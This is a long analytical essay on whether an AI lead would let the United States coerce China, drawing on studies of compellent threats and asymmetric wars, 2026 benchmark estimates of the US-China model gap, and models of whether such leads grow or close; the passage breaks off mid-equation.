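Judging whether stronger states usually get what they demand requires many cases. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. The dataset excludes deterrent threats, threats between countries already at war, and warnings without a clear demand. A threat counts as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait, even though the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out.

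Targets complied in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. Stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones:

| Challenger's position | Threats | Target complied |
|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

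Only six threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded, and none was made during the American nuclear monopoly. Sechser judges that only one of them, the Soviet threat to France during the 1956 Suez crisis, plausibly hinted at nuclear use.

These comparisons do not account for other differences between the cases, as Sechser warns. The same is true of his finding that half the threats succeeded when the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, compared with one in eight when it did not. Visible preparations may persuade a target that the challenger is serious. But challengers may also be more willing to mobilise over the issues they care about most, in which case the issue, rather than the troops, explains some of the difference.

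### The dispute over nuclear superiority

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied fifty-two pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces. His later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. With only fifty-two pairings, the size of that effect could depend heavily on how he classified a few of them.

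Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest of risk-taking. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow until the other backs down. A state with nuclear superiority expects to suffer less in such a war, so it can tolerate more danger.

Suppose each side would lose 10 by backing down, and the weaker side expects a nuclear war to do it 1,000 in damage. It should give way once the chance of war passes 1 percent, because 1 percent of 1,000 is 10. If the stronger side expects only 500 in damage, it can hold out until the chance reaches 2 percent, so it wins. But if the weaker side cares three times as much about the dispute, it would lose 30 by backing down. It can then hold out until 3 percent, so it wins despite its smaller arsenal. Kroenig also found some evidence that political stakes affect who prevails.

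In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) used the collection of compellent threats and found that nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. They argue that a threat is more likely to work if the challenger could simply seize what it wants and could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they cannot occupy territory and a state that used them to settle a limited dispute would do itself serious harm in other ways.

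The two studies can disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear powers, compared the two arsenals and asked which side got what it wanted, even if that was only to keep what it had. The other study's collection of threats includes many states without nuclear weapons, and a challenger counts as successful only if it made the target change something.

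The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates the difference. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, which fits Kroenig's finding. Sechser's figures above include the same crisis among threats made without a nuclear advantage, because both countries had nuclear weapons and he recorded only whether a state had them, not how many.

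In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) argued that the collection must be flawed. In some of the statistical tests in Sechser and Fuhrmann's appendix, weak states seemed better at coercion than strong ones, which he thought contradicted two thousand years of scholarship. A commenter replied that the balance of conventional power was statistically significant in only one of the 69 tests there, so there was no such finding to explain. Kroenig counted differently and pointed to ten of 29 tests in which the challenger's nuclear weapons seemed to be a handicap.

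Another commenter suggested that weak states might avoid crises unless the odds favoured them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, mainly criticise the debate for neglecting this kind of selection. They argue that most studies do not properly account for how states choose which disputes to press, so both sides have drawn conclusions their evidence cannot support.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a strong state has a hundred disputes with weaker ones, and in seventy of them the other side gives way without being threatened. The strong state threatens its opponents in the other thirty, and ten comply. A less powerful state also has a hundred disputes, but its opponents give way without being threatened in only twenty. Of the remaining eighty opponents, it threatens only the twenty most likely to yield, and twelve comply.

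| | Gave way without a threat | Threatened | Complied with the threat | Success rate of threats | Disputes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 70 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 80 |
| Less powerful state | 20 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 32 |

The strong state's threats fail twice as often as they succeed, yet it gets its way in far more disputes. Those success rates are close to the ones Sechser found for challengers with higher and lower military spending. His figures are therefore compatible with superiority being either very useful or useless, since nobody has counted the quiet concessions. Kroenig says his result holds after he corrects for selection into crises, and he argued in the blog debate that selection could not explain Sechser and Fuhrmann's results either. Such corrections depend on assumptions about disputes that never became crises, which researchers cannot observe directly.

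*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises differ, for instance in how much opportunity they give leaders to signal their resolve, and that superiority matters more in some than in others. The result of a study that pools them therefore depends on how many of each kind it includes.

A confrontation between the United States and China would resemble Kroenig's cases in that both states have nuclear weapons. But an AI leader that used threats to make its rival give something up would be attempting what Sechser and Fuhrmann studied. Kroenig's result is better evidence that a lead would help a state stand firm in a crisis than that it could help the state extract concessions. Both studies are also about nuclear weapons, and an AI lead that improved cyber operations or conventional forces might come closer to meeting Sechser and Fuhrmann's two conditions than nuclear weapons do.

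### Why a weak state refuses

Selection may explain part of the poor record of strong challengers, but a weaker state might also rationally refuse a demand it could tolerate. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a target worries about its reputation. If it gives in once, the challenger may conclude that it will give in again and return with another demand.

Suppose the target of a threat would lose 30 by complying with the demand and 50 by fighting. If it would never face another demand, it should comply. But if it sees an 80 percent chance of a second demand of the same size, its expected loss from complying is 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 54, and fighting is the better choice. The challenger could still get its way by asking for less or by offering something in return. An offer worth 10 would reduce the expected loss from complying to 44.

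In Sechser's theory, the challenger often fails to make such an offer because it does not know how much the target fears for its reputation. A powerful challenger is more likely to make this mistake because it tends to underestimate the target's fear and so offers too little compensation. Its strength also gives the target more reason to be afraid, since a challenger that can easily enforce this demand could easily enforce later ones too.

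Sechser uses the example of the 1939 dispute between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted the border moved further from Leningrad, a naval base at Hanko and several islands, and he offered Finland a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, even though the Soviet Union had more than forty times its population. Soviet troops invaded at the end of November. Finland fought for more than three months and then gave up more land than Stalin had originally asked for, but over 100,000 Soviet troops died in the war. Both governments would have been better off with a deal that the Finns could trust to be final.

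A strong state may also struggle to show that it means its threats, because mobilising troops is a convincing signal only if it requires sacrifice. If a state can mobilise cheaply and expects few casualties, its preparations are weaker evidence of how much it cares. An AI leader with large robotic forces could face an extreme version of this problem, since sending machines to a border would put none of its own people at risk. The target might expect the first strike and still doubt that the leader would keep fighting once the war became expensive.

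### When the weaker side fights

Organski thought that a much weaker state would be foolish to fight. In practice, much weaker states have often won. Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), examined about two hundred wars since 1800 in which one side was much more powerful. He measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. Because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, he halved the stronger side's score, and he included a war only if that side still had at least five times the power of the other. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of these wars overall, but its success rate fell steadily:

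| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to how the two sides fight. A strong state usually wins when both use the same approach, as when two regular armies meet in the open. It does worse when the approaches differ, as when a regular army faces guerrillas who avoid battle and wait for it to tire. He also considers whether weak states have acquired better weapons, whether nationalism has made occupation harder, and whether democracies are less willing than dictatorships to fight brutally. Andrew Mack had earlier argued that the weaker side cares more because its survival is at stake. Arreguín-Toft thinks this explains why strong states lose but not why they now lose more often.

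One of his examples contrasts the quick American success in Afghanistan in 2002 with the Soviet failure there in the 1980s, but the Taliban's return to power in 2021 has weakened that contrast.

His figures have limited bearing on AI because his measure of power leaves out technology. A side with five times the people and soldiers might have had better weapons or worse ones. Many of the wars were also fights over colonies or occupied territory, where the stronger side had to control a population. An AI leader would face that difficulty if it wanted a rival to accept a new government or keep obeying instructions, but not if it wanted only to destroy the rival's navy or disable its power grid.

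The war the United States began against Iran in early 2026 may become another important case, but its lessons are not yet clear. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that the United States lost a war it should have won because it had not built large forces of cheap, AI-controlled drones. Only about three months before the war, the Pentagon had published a plan to raise its drone production to 300,000 by 2027. Ferguson puts that at roughly a twentieth of what Ukraine was making. He expects AI to strengthen major powers that modernise, and rejects the idea that drones favour small countries.

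Ferguson's essay is an opinion piece, and he describes the result inconsistently, as a defeat in one place and a "stalemate/strategic victory" for Iran in another. His claim that a better-equipped American force would have won is impossible to test. Judging the war as an attempt at coercion requires knowing what Washington demanded before it attacked and what Tehran conceded afterwards, and Ferguson does not establish either.

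### What the leader asks for

An AI leader's chances of getting its way would depend on what it demanded as well as the size of its lead. China might give way over a minor trade dispute to avoid a dangerous confrontation, but resist the same threat over Taiwan. In the brinkmanship example above, a stake three times as large outweighed an advantage that halved the expected damage from war. A leader that looked only at the capability gap could easily overestimate what its threats would achieve.

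A leading state would also have to convince the follower that its demands would stop, and the more powerful it is, the harder this becomes. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a reputation for restraint can help. Stalin could offer Finland land in exchange for the territory he wanted, but he had no convincing way to promise that he would demand nothing more.

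States find it hardest to accept demands that would leave them less able to resist later ones. In 1938 Czechoslovakia, under pressure from Germany and abandoned by its allies, gave up the border regions that contained most of its fortifications. Germany occupied Prague less than six months later. A demand that China close its largest data centres or stop training advanced models would be similar, because by complying China would give up its means of catching up while the leader kept improving.

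## Measuring the gap between AI leaders and followers

Estimates from 2026 place the best Chinese AI models anywhere from almost level with the best American ones to nine months behind them. Some of that range reflects real differences between tests and between models. The rest comes from describing the same gap in different units, such as points, percentages and months.

### From test scores to months

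Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It set the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI finds that the frontier, the best score any model has reached, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An estimate that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year.

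Dividing a gap in points by this yearly gain turns it into a lead in time:

lead in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ frontier's gain per year

If scores rise 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lead of four months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The best American model on Epoch's list at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. At 14 points a year, that 5.2-point gap is a lead of 4.4 months.

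That figure is imprecise, because Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models had passed the lower bound in December 2025 and the upper bound in April 2026, so Kimi K3 may have been three to seven months behind, even if the American scores were exactly right.

The frontier also moves in jumps, because companies release models weeks or months apart. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the release of the next frontier model above the follower's score, which makes the lag look short, or from the last one below it, which makes the lag look long. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit smooth trend lines to both sides and compare them.

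The choice of method can matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, scores 139.7 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1 had passed that level 34 days earlier, but the last frontier model below it, o1-mini, was more than four months old. Dividing the score gap between R1 and o1 by the yearly gain gives a lag of two and a half months. Someone could therefore truthfully cite a lag of one month to argue that China had caught up, or four months to argue that it had not.

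### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A follower that stays seven months behind the leader may still fall further behind in what its models can do. This happens whenever progress speeds up, because the leader's models improve more in seven months than they used to.

One measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by other organisations are closer to four months. In cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past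 earlier projections*.

If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a lag of *L* months means that the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as the follower's. For a lag of seven months:

| Doubling time | Doublings in seven months | Leader's task length ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| 89 days | 2.4 | 5.3 |

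Epoch's scale gives a similar result. Models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by about 6 points a year, so seven months of progress equaled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, seven months of progress equals more than 8 points.

A leader with a ratio of five is not necessarily five times as dangerous. A model that can work for ten hours instead of two might make no difference to a naval battle, or it might be the first that can break into a defended network unaided. For deterrence, the lag in months measures how long the leader has before the follower can do the same things, and the ratio gives some idea of what the leader could do in the meantime.

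### What evaluators found in 2026

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch's scores for individual models show that the lag depends heavily on which Chinese model one picks. The table below dates each lag from the first American model to score at least as high, which makes lags look short.

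| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
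| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 months |

Two models released four days apart in April have lags of five months and eight and a half months. The five-month lag is the better measure of the national gap, because that gap depends on the best model a country has.

Many evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it, while a closed model stays on the developer's servers. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so people often use the open-closed gap to estimate the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI puts that gap at an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The two figures do not match, because 8 points at a rate of 14 a year would be nearly seven months. This is likely because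 a big American release can immediately widen the gap in points, while the lag in months is counted from when the frontier first passed the follower's level.

The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, in line with Epoch's score. It ran nine tests in cyber security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined them with a method from the design of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

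*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

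CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used much the same method in July. It judged GLM-5.2 roughly level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber security, it judged the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The seven-month figure comes from simulated corporate networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to cyber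 tests alone and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In cyber security, a model can be only a short time behind the leaders and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when two American systems, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2, still did far worse than the new leaders. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on 20.

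### Percentages and near parity

Reports that the gap has almost vanished usually express it as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as stating that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to a record low of 3 percent, from 15 percent earlier in the year.

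A small percentage difference in score may correspond to a gap of several months. Kimi K3 scored 3.2 percent below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, which corresponds to a gap of 4.4 months. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored only 22 percent below Fable 5, although more than three years of rapid progress separate them. Percentage differences on this index mean very little, because Epoch could have chosen any scores for the two reference models that set its scale.

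Stanford's figure may have the same weakness. The 2025 edition of the AI Index compared the two countries' models using Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models there have ratings of around 1,500. If the 2.7 percent refers to a rating of this kind, the gap is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow lead, but it reflects the preferences of ordinary users, many of whose questions are too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

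Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, which has a maximum score of 100. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Even on this capped scale, the Chinese model missed about 14 percent more points than Anthropic's, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

Three weeks after that report, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found a much larger gap. It had rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12, scoring 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best open models that anyone could download were 26 points behind. Artificial Analysis had also replaced several tests with harder ones, so privacy alone does not explain the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the nine tests,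 which covered work in a computer terminal.

Another American release changed the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 18 points. It also suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but gives no method for that figure. The index has no published yearly gain on its new scale, so the gap in points cannot yet be converted into months.

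### Which way the errors run

Saturated tests, on which the best models score near the maximum, make the gap look too small. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored between 95 and 100 percent on the three mathematics competitions in CAISI's evaluation. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one of them, by 97.8 percent to 95.0. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7.

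Tuning a model to well-known tests has the same effect. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, a quarter of CAISI's figure. Followers may also make the gap look smaller through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a LessWrong post, argues that distilled models do well on common and benchmark-like tasks but worse on unusual ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain that model's weak cyber results. Several Chinese companies deny that they depend on distillation, and outsiders cannot easily check.

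Unreleased models can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the follower is seven months behind, the leader waits three months to release each new model, and the follower waits one. Release dates would then show a lag of only five months. If the follower waited longer than the leader, release dates would overstate the lag. Chinese developers do sometimes hold models back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk.

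Testing restricted versions of the leader's models makes the leader look weaker. The public versions of the best American models refuse or block much offensive cyber work, so testing them measures the safeguards as well as the ability. CAISI avoids this by testing American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, though the refusals trained into the models remain.

Some errors make the gap look too large. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Treating the gap between open and closed models as the gap between countries also ignores China's closed models, some of which are among its best.

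An evaluator's interests can also bias its estimates. CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and DeepSeek wants customers. There is little sign that CAISI's purpose distorted its estimate, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and Epoch's independent figure for V4 Pro is close to CAISI's.

More of these errors understate the gap than overstate it, and claims of near parity rely most on the tests vulnerable to them. The best-supported estimate is that Chinese models lagged by four to eight months in mid-2026. The October scores suggest the gap has since grown, but they are weak evidence of a trend because the index had just changed its tests.

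### Computing power, economic use and armed forces

The gap between two models also depends on how much each side spends on running them. At its highest effort, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $10 a task and scored 58 on the new Artificial Analysis index. At its lowest effort, it cost about $1 a task and scored 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's best result. An American lead in models is therefore partly a lead in the chips needed to run them at high effort.

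By Segal's figures, American clusters had about five times the computing performance of China's, and the gap between individual chips is even larger. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, which can perform two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, with Nvidia's Rubin R200, which can perform fifty quadrillion and has twice the memory. These speeds are peak figures, and China could make up some of the difference by using more chips, if it could manufacture enough of them.

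China's open models are often cheap to run, which may offset part of its shortage of computing. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But prices include profit margins, and a company competing for customers may sell at a loss, so the 45-fold price gap does not mean that DeepSeek's model needs 45 times less computing.

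The ranking reverses for electricity, with China generating about twice as much as the United States. But Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. Qian regards advanced chips and memory as the real constraint, because China cannot turn spare power into AI without them.

Economic use is harder to compare because it has no common unit. According to Stanford indicators listed in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30 and attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment, but China led in scientific publications and robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States.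 Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, but their numbers suggest that Chinese factories are used to automating, which could help them adopt better systems later.

Chinese policy documents are a poor guide to actual AI use. In August 2025 the government set a target of 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Qian warns that foreign observers often mistake such ambitions for achievements.

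The military gap is the least visible, although deterrence depends on it most directly. No public index compares how many units on each side use AI or how well they use it, so researchers look at purchases. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts that China's armed forces had awarded in 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly comparable to US military spending on AI at the time. The report predates today's language models, and contracts do not show whether soldiers trust the systems they receive.

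### What indices of national power add

Scholars of war had to combine such measures long before AI. Their standard method is the Composite Index of National Capability, which supplied the power ratios in many of the studies of parity and preponderance. The index averages a country's shares of the world total in six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

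The index favors large countries. In 2007 it gave China 19.9 percent of the world's power and the United States 14.2 percent, although few governments at the time would have expected China to win a war between them. An AI breakthrough would also affect the index mostly through increased electricity use.

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that such measures count a country's gross resources and ignore its costs. A large, poor population produces a great deal but consumes most of it, and the government has to police and protect all those people. A state can use against others only the net resources that remain after these costs. In the nineteenth century China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost the Opium Wars.

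As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplies gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person. The International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 show how sensitive the result is to the choice of prices:

| | United States | China | Ratio of net resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| At market exchange rates | $30.5 trillion; $89,000 per person | $19.2 trillion; $13,700 per person | 10 to 1 |
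| Adjusted for local prices | $30.5 trillion; $89,000 per person | $40.7 trillion; $29,000 per person | 2.3 to 1 |

Beckley's measure would rise sharply in an AI boom. If AI raised American output by 20 percent and the population stayed the same, GDP and GDP per capita would each grow by 20 percent, and their product would grow by 44 percent. The measure would reflect AI's effect on wealth, but not a cyber weapon that added nothing to GDP.

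A good index of power should at least help predict who gets their way in a dispute. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested how well the capability ratio (one state's score on the composite index divided by the two states' combined score) predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes. It did barely better than guessing. They then used machine learning to find the best way to combine the same underlying data. The new measure, called the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio.

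Their measure also changes a finding about bargaining by Reed and his colleagues, who had reported that conflict is more likely where power and benefits diverge. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated that study with their own measure, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits was much stronger than its rival. This suggests that a large AI lead would be most dangerous if held by a government that felt the present order gave it too little.

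The test gives reason to doubt that a ratio of models or chips measures bargaining power. Carroll and Kenkel could learn which combinations of steel, soldiers and population mattered because they had records of almost two centuries of disputes. No comparable record exists for AI, so the weights in any index of AI power are guesses.

### The missile gap and what rivals can see

An attacker acts on its beliefs about the balance of power, and governments have badly misjudged that balance before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

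The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the alarming projections of Soviet strength, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish the photographs without exposing the flights. Spy satellites began to return film in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number of operational missiles was probably about four.

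Khrushchev gained little from being overrated. In 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave Berlin, but they stayed. The United States meanwhile expanded its missile programmes. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, ended the bluff by announcing publicly that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's. Khrushchev probably sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to repair that weakness.

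Beliefs about the AI gap can change just as quickly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, had estimated the American lead at six to nine months. Within weeks, The Next Web (2026) reported, he said GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI found that the same model was about six months behind. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

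A Chinese leader who believed that figure might conclude that the American lead was too small to affect a war over Taiwan, while an American leader who believed in an eight-month lead might expect China to back down. Both governments probably have better information than newspapers print. But Eisenhower did too, and the American build-up still followed public alarm more than his private doubts.

American anxiety does not seem to depend much on the measured gap. Qian found that people in Washington wanted the United States to be further ahead before it slowed AI development, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian attributes this to fears about China's talent, data and electricity that persist whatever the benchmarks show. If so, a larger lead may not make the leader feel secure, and better measurement alone may not calm either side.

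Each government can photograph the other's data centres by satellite and roughly estimate their computing capacity from their cooling equipment and power lines. Trade records and smuggling investigations help it count the other's chips. These methods cannot show what a data centre is training or how good the result is, which also complicates any plan to sabotage a rival's most dangerous project.

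American and Chinese evaluators have unequal access to each other's models. American evaluators can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on their own machines for as long as they like and try to remove its safeguards. Chinese evaluators can generally use the leading American models only through the companies' servers, with the safeguards on. They may therefore underestimate American cyber capability in particular, which would weaken deterrence. The imbalance would shrink if more Chinese developers kept their best models closed, but the US government would then know less about China's capabilities.

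## Whether an AI lead grows or closes

An AI lead can deter a rival only while it lasts. Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026, and the value of that lag to the United States depends on whether it is shrinking or growing. A follower that expects to catch up next year can refuse a demand today and negotiate later from a better position, but one that expects to fall further behind will be in a weaker position if it waits.

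### How followers catch up

Developers help their rivals by publishing. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on answering. Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, that this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that knows an approach works can skip many of the experiments that would have failed.

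Latecomers also save money because progress at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns. If so, the leader spends more on its next advance than a follower spends to reproduce its previous one.

Distillation goes further than imitation, because the follower trains its own model on the leader's answers to many questions. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), Chinese companies barred from access have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. The follower avoids much of the cost of producing its own training data, but it still needs chips. It can also learn only from models it can access, so distillation is more useful for staying close behind the leader than for overtaking it.

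Theft can close a gap much faster. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A thief would still need chips to run the model and engineers to improve it, so theft could eliminate a lead in models but leave a lead in computing power intact.

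Diffusion of this kind has ended large technological leads before. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter article by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, cites Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery, which eroded despite efforts to protect it, and American dominance in semiconductors.

### What could make a lead grow

AI may differ from those technologies because it can help improve itself. If the leader's models do much of the designing of their successors, the leader's research speeds up while the follower's continues at the old pace. A leader may also learn from its millions of customers, whose use shows where a model fails and supplies data for correcting it. And a leader that earns more from AI can buy more chips, which let it serve more customers and run more experiments.

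These processes reinforce one another, so it is hard to judge by intuition whether they outweigh copying and theft. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND report that the newsletter article summarises, uses a mathematical model to compare them. It defines a "decisive economic advantage" as an early lead that feeds itself and that the follower cannot offset in time, whatever policies it adopts. This depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking as well as on its size, so a slight lead may qualify, while a large one does not if the follower is steadily catching up.

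### The three equations

Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leading and a following economy. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive their technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely each has put AI to work across its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in their capacity to run AI. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader whose technology was 1.5 times as productive as the follower's would then have technology 2.25 times as productive.

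The gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

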